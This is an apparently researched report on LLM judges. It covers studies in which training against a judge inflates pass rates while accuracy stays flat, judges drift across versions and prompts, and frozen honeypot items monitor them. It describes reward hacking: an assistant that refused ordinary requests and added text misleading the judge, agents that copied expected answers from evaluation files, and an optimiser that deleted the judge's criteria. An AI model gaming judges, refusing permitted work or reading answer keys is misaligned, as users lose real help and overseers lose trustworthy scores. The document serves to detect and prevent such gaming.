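Unlike best-of-*n* selection, training changes the assistant itself, so that it writes more of whatever the judge accepts. This can happen even if the assistant is never told that a judge exists. The assistant produces varied answers to a request, the judge wrongly accepts some of them, and training makes similar answers more likely. The next round then contains more such answers, the judge accepts more of them, and the score rises again.

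Suppose an assistant solves 20 of 100 problems and gets the other 80 wrong. The judge accepts the 20 correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so it reports a success rate of 60%. If each round of training doubles the odds that the judge accepts a wrong answer, the reported rate rises to 73%, 84% and then 91%, while the true rate stays at 20%. The true rate can even fall if the judge scores a polished wrong answer above a clumsy correct one.

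Judges can have serious weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2025) showed that a "null model", which gives the same answer to every request, could top the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard.

### An audit with a hidden answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* uses a *hidden answer key*, a set of correct answers withheld from both the judge and the training process, to measure the effect of training. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question and then judged them itself, without a reference solution. It was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of these answers, which made the answer that the judge had accepted more likely relative to the one that it had rejected.

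On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy according to the hidden key stayed at about 0.20. If *a* is the accuracy, *T* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the pass rate is

$$p = aT + (1-a)F$$

In the run with the smallest effect, *T* stayed at 0.96 while *F* rose from 0.65 to 0.91, so the whole increase in the pass rate came from wrong answers. These were neatly written solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they had become slightly shorter on average.

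Most of the final 0.74 gap between pass rate and accuracy existed before training, when the judge passed 72% of answers and only 21% were correct. Training added about 0.23. In a control experiment that based the reward on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about 0.03, so the judge's verdicts caused the increase, not the training method.

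The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without its usual reasoning. With reasoning switched on, accuracy before training was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct. The paper explains this pattern by noting that the gap can never exceed 1 − *a*. This limit holds for any judge because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, so it shows where large gaps are possible but not where they will occur. A judge can also be lax when the gap is small. In one run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training.

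Whether gaming appears also depends partly on chance. When Google's Gemma 3 12B judged and trained on its own answers, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. One training run without gaming is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Whether other judges accept the same errors

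Other judges then scored the Qwen3-4B model's answers from before and after training. The table shows the run with the smallest effect. The pass rates are calculated from the published acceptance rates and the average accuracy. The panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges passes an answer only if all three accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Pass rate, before | After |
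|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 66% | 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 65% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 81% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 50% | 57% |

The pass rate rose under every judge, although the assistant had not improved. With Llama as the judge, it rose by about 5 points, a quarter of the rise under the training judge, so a developer who swapped to Llama would have had reason to be suspicious. Gemma's verdicts showed a rise of 12 points, which a developer could easily have taken as confirmation that more than half of the improvement was real.

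The panel accepted nearly as many wrong answers as Llama alone. After training, it accepted 65% of wrong answers, averaged over all three training runs. On 117 questions, all three judges accepted a wrong answer even though none of them had accepted the model's earlier answer.

Using the panel as the training judge made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. For Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. Training against a strict panel rewards a wrong answer only if every member accepts it, and a new judge is likely to accept many of those answers too.

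The Qwen3-4B judge accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers when its instructions told it to recompute each solution and reject it if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In another version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only a match. When this version provided the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The model's accuracy stayed flat, so the procedure prevented inflated scores but did not make the model better at mathematics.

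Such a judge checks answers against its own solution, so it needs problems that it can solve and that have a final answer to match. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the GSM8K problems when it could reason. In the experiment with Gemma, the solving judge also had reasoning switched on and eight times as many tokens as the ordinary judge, so part of the difference may come from the extra computation.

### Judges that reason before scoring

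Because open-ended requests have no final answer to match, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9 to provide about 164,000 training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reason first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The judges then supplied the reward for training three assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

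When the judges did not reason, most assistants eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell sharply by the end of training. Scoring with this second judge clearly exposed the gaming. Larger training judges delayed the fall in scores but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

When the judges reasoned, both scores rose. The score from gpt-oss-120b climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from a trained assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. They changed the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to target this behaviour, but it still gave the answers high scores.

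The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, the assistant scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts section. Another assistant, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, also relied on text that misled the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both.

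A high score from gpt-oss-120b is weak evidence of quality in these experiments, because the training judges learned from that model's outputs. Its reasoning seems to have mattered more than its scores. When the reasoning judges learned from the scores alone, the 4-billion-parameter judge still agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well (85.1, down from 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but assistants trained against such judges no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. A judge that has learned to reason like another probably shares many of its errors, so an assistant that exploits the first can exploit both. The GPT-4.1 result shows that this can happen even when neither judge learned directly from the other.

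Agreement on ordinary answers also failed to predict which judges would resist gaming. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely (87.8) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but gpt-oss-120b scored the assistants trained against it far lower than those trained against the reasoning judge. People did not grade the answers systematically, so the study cannot show how much of any assistant's score reflected real quality.

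### Judge capability and the gap to the assistant

A better judge should be harder to game, but "better" could mean better in absolute terms or relative to the assistant. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these possibilities by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against different judges on GSM8K. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The judges saw each problem and solution without a reference answer, and their weights stayed fixed.

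Wang measured a judge's capability by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The *fooled fraction* measures how far the judge's acceptance of wrong answers has risen from its starting level *F*₀:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

The fooled fraction is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy before training was 0.33. Its fooled fraction is the average over steps 101 to 150.

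| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers accepted, start | Answers accepted, step 150 | Accuracy, step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% | 91% | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% | 88% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% | 94% | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% | 91% | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
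| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.98 |

The weakest judges came to accept every answer while accuracy collapsed. Wang also trained the models with correct labels as the reward. With those labels, the smaller model's accuracy was 0.32 at step 150, so the large falls in the table come from the judges. Its gain with correct labels was too small to distinguish from zero on a larger test, so its failure to improve under the strongest judge is weak evidence about that judge. The larger model gained 5.4 points with correct labels (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), but no more than 3.7 points at any stage under a judge.

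Over all 12 combinations of model and judge, the fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the capability gap between judge and model. The interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so 12 combinations are too few to tell which matters more. One comparison is evidence against the idea that a larger gap protects the judge. The smaller model with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger gap than the larger model with the 7-billion-parameter judge, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, after 26 steps instead of 90.

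Wang then tried to find a better predictor than AUC. The most promising candidate correctly ordered two of three pairs of new judges, while AUC correctly ordered all three. Random guessing would order three judges perfectly one time in six, so this test was inconclusive. The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the assistant. Only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and that judge solved about as many problems as the model did.

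Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the numbers and the sample answers. The experiments covered only one task and used small models, with two to four runs per combination, so the result needs repeating before a developer relies on AUC to choose a training judge.

### Forecasting which weakness training will find

A judge may have many weaknesses, and training will not expose all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a weakness matters only if the model sometimes produces answers that trigger it. Their judges were given the correct answer to each mathematics problem and only had to check for a match, but most of them sometimes accepted responses that contained no solution.

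Lyu and colleagues define the *exposure* of a weakness as the expected number of rewarded answers per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{model produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

Here *N*, the number of answers per step, is 256. Suppose the model produces one kind of empty response in 1% of its answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. That kind is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. Another kind, which the model produces in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts 60% of the time, is rewarded about 6.1 times. Training will probably reinforce the second kind sooner, although a test of the judge alone would identify the first as the bigger danger.

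Such responses occurred too rarely on their own to test this. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fell into any of 14 known types, and training without added examples led to no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on data in which each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They produced three starting models, rotating the shares among the types, and trained these models against seven judges.

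Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the weakness where exploitation first took hold had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that weakness in six runs, and the model's production rate alone identified it in two. Exposure also separated exploited weaknesses from the rest slightly better than the acceptance rate did (AUC 0.974 against 0.937).

The stronger evidence comes from ten runs for which Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In six, they added only two weaknesses, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from the acceptance rate or the production rate. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which weakness would be exploited first and the period in which exploitation would begin, although it always began before the middle of that period. In the other four runs, they used a rule to block one weakness,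 and exposure correctly predicted which would be exploited next in three of the four. In the remaining run, the judge accepted answers using the predicted weakness 30% of the time, barely more often than the model's average answer (26%), so exploiting it offered little advantage in training.

The difficulty of the problems mattered as well, because GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

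$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An empty response has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight answers in its group that the judge accepts, and 0.72 if it is one of five accepted. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, exploitation occurred on hard problems but not on easy ones, and in no pair did it occur only on easy ones.

The forecast covers only the first weakness. In three of the six runs with two added weaknesses, the other one later took over, so a developer who blocks the first may soon face another. The forecast also requires a list of weaknesses, which would be hard to write for Wang's judges. In samples from runs with the main judges, most of the answers that fooled them were ordinary-looking solutions with a wrong step or a calculation error.

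This difference may explain why the two studies disagree about accurate judges. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling ordinary correct answers from wrong ones tended to be harder to fool. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on ordinary answers predicted which judges would be harder to fool worse than chance. A specialised judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The specialised judge accepted empty responses, which almost never appear among ordinary answers, so an accuracy test would not reveal that weakness. A developer should test the judge on both ordinary answers and empty responses before training.

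### Tuning prompts instead of models

An assistant can also learn a judge's preferences through changes to its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which one LLM repeatedly rewrote another's prompt and kept changes that raised a score, without changing any model's weights.

One of these systems reviewed contracts, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain standard terms and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation contained them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant was no more precise at finding defects. The explanations may have sounded more professional, but a user relying on the reviews would not have benefited from the change.

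Tuning the judge's own prompt can go wrong in the same way. Wahi's team wanted an LLM to rate code repositories from 1 to 5 as expert engineers would. Its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, the ratings matched for 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting does not explain all of the drop, because engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model adjusted to match their ratings labelled the rest, so the source of the labels changed along with the repositories. The first version of the prompt had matched 46.3% of the labels in the full set, and tuning added only three matches. Four rounds of changes to the criteria and checking instructions had produced no gain, and the improvement came from making the judge give its reasons before its score.

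In an early prototype, the optimiser deleted the judge's criteria. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software filled in a rating of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the average human rating than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The measurements in Wahi's report mostly come from single runs on private systems, so outsiders can't check them, but they do show that gaming needs only a search process and a flawed score.

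### Exposing gaming with a second judge or an answer key

A developer can look for gaming with a judge swap by scoring the answers from before and after training with both the original judge and a second judge, then comparing the gains. The second judge must have had no part in the training or in choosing which version of the assistant to keep. Gaming is easiest to see when the second judge's score falls, as it did with Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges. But a fall is only a reason to investigate, because the second judge may score a real improvement lower.

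When both judges' scores rise, the assistant may have improved or may have exploited errors that the judges share. Comparing the two gains can help distinguish these cases if both judges use the scale in the same way. Gaming seems easier to detect when the training judge is weak. Wang had Llama 3.2 3B judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled Llama. Answers that had fooled the two stronger judges fooled it more often, although some answers in the strongest judge's sample were actually correct.

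A hidden answer key, such as the correct answers to a set of mathematics problems, is stronger because it does not depend on how convincing an answer sounds. The developer checks a random sample of answers against the key before and after training, then subtracts the change in accuracy from the change in the judge's pass rate. Comparing changes removes the effect of the judge's initial leniency. The sample also has to be large enough. With 200 questions, the standard error of Wang's accuracy figures was about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a small decline.

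The system being tested must not have access to the answer key. Some of Wahi's agents could open files from earlier evaluations, where they found the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract review test, while the same system passed 68.1% without access to any files. The perfect score revealed the copying, because one case contained a labelling mistake that made it impossible to pass honestly.

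The program that checks answers against the key can also make mistakes. During Wang's training runs, some models stopped marking their final answer in the requested format, and the original checker counted correct answers as wrong. Wang replaced it with a more flexible one, but in a sample of answers that the new checker marked wrong and the judges accepted, 5.7% were correct. Errors like these make gaming look worse than it is, so someone should read a sample of the disagreements between the judge and the checker.

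Open-ended requests have no answer key, so people have to grade answers from before and after training instead, without knowing which are which. The graders should see the complete answers, because anything a program removes before grading may be what misled the judge.

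## How a judge's standard drifts

An assistant's score can change from one month to the next even when its answers stay the same. When a judge rescores stored answers, their quality, *q*, is fixed, so the change in system *i*'s average score is

$$\Delta s_i = \Delta c + \Delta d_i + \text{noise}$$

As in a judge swap, a change in severity, *c*, does not change the systems' ranks if the judge rescores every system, but noise or a change in the judge-by-system interaction, *d*, can.

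| What changes | What moves | Can ranks change? |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind the service name | Severity, interaction and noise | Yes |
| The prompt or rubric | Severity, and interaction if the edit rewards habits that only some systems have | Yes |
| Settings or the parser | Mostly noise, but interaction if failures affect some systems more than others | Yes |
| The answers, while the judge stays fixed | The judge's errors on new answers | Yes, when new systems join |

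In the last case the judge does not drift in the strict sense, because it scores old answers as it always did, but its scores for new systems may be less accurate. Tests of drift detection usually simulate the first two cases. *Who Drifted* (2026), for example, tests a drift monitor by substituting a smaller judge and making the prompt stricter.

### A new model behind the same name

Providers often offer a model under a general name and later point that name to a newer version. Developers also upgrade their judges on purpose, and many expect a newer judge to be harsher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tests this expectation on three pairs of open-weight models, which scored the same machine learning research proposals using the same prompt. Average shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

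| Version change | Average shift | Tau between versions | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Gemma's average shift is too small to distinguish from zero. In a smaller comparison of hosted models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model. A judge's release date therefore does not predict the direction of the shift.

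Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, since the open-weight judges ran at a temperature of 0.6 and two runs of the same version also differ. The version change accounts for 12 percentage points of Qwen's 37% turnover, 35 of Gemma's 39% and 14 of Mistral's 59%. Gemma's average score shifted the least, but its version change caused the most reordering. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, so the two changes nearly cancel in the average.

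These are rankings of single proposals. An assistant's average score over hundreds of answers would move less, unless the new judge consistently scores that assistant's answers higher or lower than the old one did.

Mistral's version 3.2 failed in a different way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the defects it listed distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, which was still at least 42% below the older version's. On code reviews, the same model easily separated good from bad. A developer therefore has to test a new version with the prompt and the kind of task used in the evaluation.

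A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges. The four datasets were LLMBar (whose pairs are designed to mislead judges), PandaLM, a sample from Chatbot Arena, and 200 graded answers to technical questions. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges matched the reference labels.

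| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Technical questions | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Most of the gain on LLMBar came from increasing model size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy to 61.7%. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases on the three datasets of answer pairs. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference only for that increase, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points.

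More accurate judges had less position bias. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. But the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, had the highest rate of those releases, at 14.7%.

Two versions of a judge can be similarly accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 30%, and those disagreements could favour one assistant. A developer who replaces one MiniMax release with the next therefore still needs to rescore the older systems.

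### Edited prompts and rubrics

A small edit to a judge's prompt can completely change how harshly the judge scores. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, describes a test in which ChatGPT scored the same eight saved Gemini answers with three versions of the judge. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average scores were 0.0 for the first version, 8.0 for the second and 10.0 for the third. The first version treated all eight answers as violations of the required format, while the other two treated none as violations. The first version gave every answer a 0 and the third gave every answer a 10, so neither distinguished good answers from bad ones.

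Developers usually check an edited rubric by measuring how well the judge agrees with human labels on a benchmark. *When Rubrics Backfire*, also from ICLR 2026, shows that an edit can pass this check and still lower the judge's accuracy on other data by up to 27.9 percentage points, an effect it calls *rubric-induced preference drift*. In the worst case, a Qwen3-14B judge compared answers for harmlessness. The edited rubric raised its accuracy on the benchmark from 68.6% to 70.6%, but lowered it on a different dataset from 82.6% to 54.7%, barely better than guessing. The full results are in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026).

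Ding and colleagues searched for edits that would have this effect, so their result shows how much damage a benchmark check can miss, not what a typical edit does. When they tuned the rubric to the benchmark alone, changes in the same judge's accuracy on other data ranged from −4.7 to +2.4 points across four pairs of datasets.

The harmful rubric also misled two other judge models, although the search had used only Qwen3-14B's verdicts. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma 3 27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3. A majority vote of three judges recovered only 2.2 of the 27.9 points, and requiring the edit to pass a second benchmark recovered none. A judge swap normally keeps the same rubric, so the new judge could easily make the same error.

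Reading the rubric may not reveal the drift, because people who compared the edited rubrics with the originals tended to prefer the edited ones. In one example, the edited rubric treated refusal as the safest response even to harmless requests. That would raise an assistant that refuses often above a more helpful one, so the edit affects which assistants the judge favors (interaction) as well as how harshly it scores overall (severity).

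Verdicts can also shift when the criteria stay the same. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 stored answers as safe or unsafe. One prompt gave no context. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

The drop that Gupta and colleagues highlight came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With the neutral prompt, it labelled 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers unsafe. When the prompt mentioned deployment to millions of users, the figure fell 9.8 points to 23.3%, although that prompt might be expected to make a judge more careful. The set had only 150 answers and the judge ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of the drop may be chance.

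Gupta and colleagues conclude that stated consequences make judges more lenient, but their detailed results are mixed. On the two safety benchmarks, judges became more lenient in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, answer type and stated consequence, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. On MT-Bench questions, DeepSeek-V3 labelled flawed answers unsafe up to 12.5 points less often, but labelled refusals unsafe up to 11.3 points more often. These shifts would make an assistant that refuses often score worse relative to one that gives flawed answers.

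The influence was not visible in the judge's written reasoning. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 found no mention of the stated consequences. This is surprising, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. Having someone read a sample of the traces would help rule out a fault in the search. In any case, a developer should treat a note about the purpose of the evaluation as a change to the judge, and rescore stored answers after adding one.

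### Changed settings and parsers

Raising the temperature mainly adds noise. Turning reasoning on or off can have a larger effect, because it may change which errors the judge detects. Han and Kim could not rule out this setting as the reason for GPT-6 Luna's poor results.

Verdicts that a parser cannot read can affect scores. In a pilot, Ayyagari asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for free-text verdicts, and about 24% did not parse. Ayyagari then required a fixed output format. A developer who makes the same improvement halfway through a series of evaluations may see scores change, depending on how the old parser handled unreadable verdicts.

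Suppose a quarter of the verdicts are unreadable and an assistant wins 70% of the rest. If the software drops the unreadable ones, the win rate is 70%. If it records each of them as a win for slot A, the win rate is 65% when the assistant's position is random and 77.5% when the assistant is always in slot A. Ranks can change if some assistants cause more unreadable verdicts than others, for example because their long answers push the judge past its token limit.

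This problem affects one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which two judges debated each pair of answers for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points from the first round to the final verdict. But the software recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as A and did not save the raw responses. Some of the gain may have come from real verdicts replacing these defaults, and Yang and colleagues caution against crediting it to the debate. With the raw responses, the researchers could have run a corrected parser without calling the judges again.

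### A fixed judge and newer answers

A judge can become less accurate as assistants improve, even if a developer changes nothing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using nine judges fine-tuned for grading, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods. Each judge saw a right and a wrong answer to a difficult mathematics problem, both from the same model, and had to pick the right one in both orders.

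The answers came from weaker models, mostly older, that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and stronger models that solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

Part of that loss might be because a strong model's wrong answers are harder to spot. Retraining gives a fairer comparison because it changes only the judge and keeps the test answers the same. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine retrained judges were also less accurate on the weaker models' answers than on the stronger models' answers, which would be unlikely if the stronger models' answers were just harder to judge. A judge apparently learns to recognise the mistakes of the models whose answers it was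 trained on.

The retrained judges lost little accuracy on older answers. On the weaker models' answers, they scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the judges they would replace. Continuing to train the old judge on new answers takes less compute than full retraining. In a test of three judges, two trained this way scored within a point of their fully retrained versions on the stronger models' answers.

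New questions can also lower a fine-tuned judge's accuracy. Singh and colleagues compared accuracy on new answers to questions from the judge's training data with accuracy on questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer who refreshes a benchmark's questions every year may therefore make a fine-tuned judge less accurate even if the assistants stay the same.

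The study used model strength as a proxy for time, though some of the "weak" models came out after some of the "strong" ones. It also tested only fine-tuned judges. A general-purpose model that grades from a prompt has no grading data to go out of date, but it may still miss errors that only newer assistants make.

An ageing judge is hard to notice because J₂(*y*) − J₁(*y*), the part of a score change that measures drift, is zero. All the judge's additional error appears in the other part, so it looks like a change in the assistant. If the judge accepts more of a new assistant's wrong answers, the assistant seems to have improved more than it has.

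A fixed judge's scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the ten systems in Ayyagari's study an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves very little room for a better assistant to score higher.

### What pinning a version prevents

*Pinning* a judge means requesting a specific model version instead of a general name that the provider can reassign to another version. It prevents unannounced upgrades. If the developer also stores the exact prompt, rubric, settings and parser code with each result, nobody can change those unnoticed either.

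A judge pinned to one version can still vary from run to run, as Ayyagari's repeated runs showed, and it may not always run on the same system. Many developers reach models through a routing service, which may send each request to a different hosting company. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that a developer who fixes the version but accepts the default routing "has pinned a name, not an instrument". The paper's procedure also fixes the hosting company, turns off automatic substitution, and discards and repeats any request that reached the wrong host.

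The host can also change how it runs a model without changing the version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares one fixed version's answers to moral questions in June and August. One component of the model's bias halved while a related component stayed the same, so a developer who monitored only the second would have concluded that nothing had changed. The likely cause was a change in when the model reasoned. In June, it reasoned in 59% of trials. When the researchers later requested maximum effort to try to restore that behaviour, it reasoned in every trial, and no setting available to the user restored the June behaviour exactly.

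A pinned version lasts only as long as the provider keeps it available. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. Developers who run an open-weight judge on their own machines avoid this risk and also control the software that serves it. Even then, the judge will become outdated as new assistants appear, and it will keep any errors it had when they pinned it.

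Most long-running benchmarks will therefore have to change judges at some point, if only to save money. SpeechMap, a public benchmark of how AI models respond to requests for contentious speech, switched its default judge from GPT-4o to Grok 4.1 Fast, which cut the average cost of judging a model from $9.91 to $0.66. The team rescored its existing data with the new judge and reported that the share of requests answered completely changed very little for most models. In the same update, the team announced that xAI, which makes Grok, had lost first place among AI companies to Mistral, so the switch did not put the new judge's own company on top. But the results for a few models could still have changed more, and a company's rank may depend on those models.

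Rescoring every system, as SpeechMap did, keeps a ranking consistent. If that is too expensive, the old and new scores need separate labels. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* recommends never pooling results from different versions of a judge. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes how this public collection of evaluations tracks changes. Each evaluation has a comparability version, which goes up when a change might make new scores incomparable with old ones, and a changelog that gives the reason. The version for MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, rose from 3 to 4 in February 2026 with an update that included a longer time limit per sample. A similar version number could cover a judge's model, prompt, settings and parser.

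## Designing honeypot items that should always get the same score

Recording a judge's version and settings makes changes traceable, but a developer still has to measure whether the judge's standard has moved. A honeypot item does this with a question, an answer and a correct score that all stay frozen. If *a* is the frozen answer, *h* its correct score, and J₁ and J₂ the judge's average scores on two dates, the judge's error changes by

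$$[J_2(a) - h] - [J_1(a) - h] = J_2(a) - J_1(a)$$

This equation has no term for the assistant, and *Who Drifted* bases its monitor on that fact. When the assistant gets better or worse, the answers that arrive each day change, but the frozen ones stay the same. A lasting shift in the frozen answers' scores that exceeds the judge's noise must therefore come from the judging side, meaning the judge's model, prompt, settings, parser or hosting company.

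Subtracting the judge's old score from its new score for the same answer also cancels out the correct score, so drift shows up even on stored answers that nobody has labelled. A label helps the developer decide what to do about the drift. If people gave an answer a 6 and the judge's score for it falls from 7 to 6, the judge has drifted and become more accurate on that answer.

### Precedents in exam grading and crowdsourcing

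Exam programmes have the same problem because their graders change. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) reports long-term trends in American students' test results. According to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), NAEP staff re-score responses from an earlier assessment while grading new ones, and compare the second scores with the originals. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers one such case, in which graders in 2020 re-scored reading responses that nine-year-olds had written for the 2012 assessment.

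Two graders in the same year sometimes disagree, so NCES uses their level of agreement as the baseline. For questions with two or three score levels, agreement with the old scores should be within 8 points of the agreement between graders in the earlier year, and kappa should exceed 0.7. Questions with four to six levels have looser limits of 10 points and 0.6.

Agreement rates do not show the direction of a change. Suppose 100 responses were graded pass or fail, half of them passed, and the original graders agreed with one another on 95. If this year's graders match the old scores on 88, the result satisfies both rules, with a kappa of about 0.76. But if 11 of the 12 changes are from pass to fail, the pass rate has dropped by 10 points. A developer should track the judge's average signed error as well as its agreement with the labels.

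NAEP also has "anchor papers", which are used to train graders, whereas an anchor set for an LLM judge should not be used to teach the judge its standard. According to NCES, staff choose the papers, along with practice and qualifying sets, from 200 sample responses per question.

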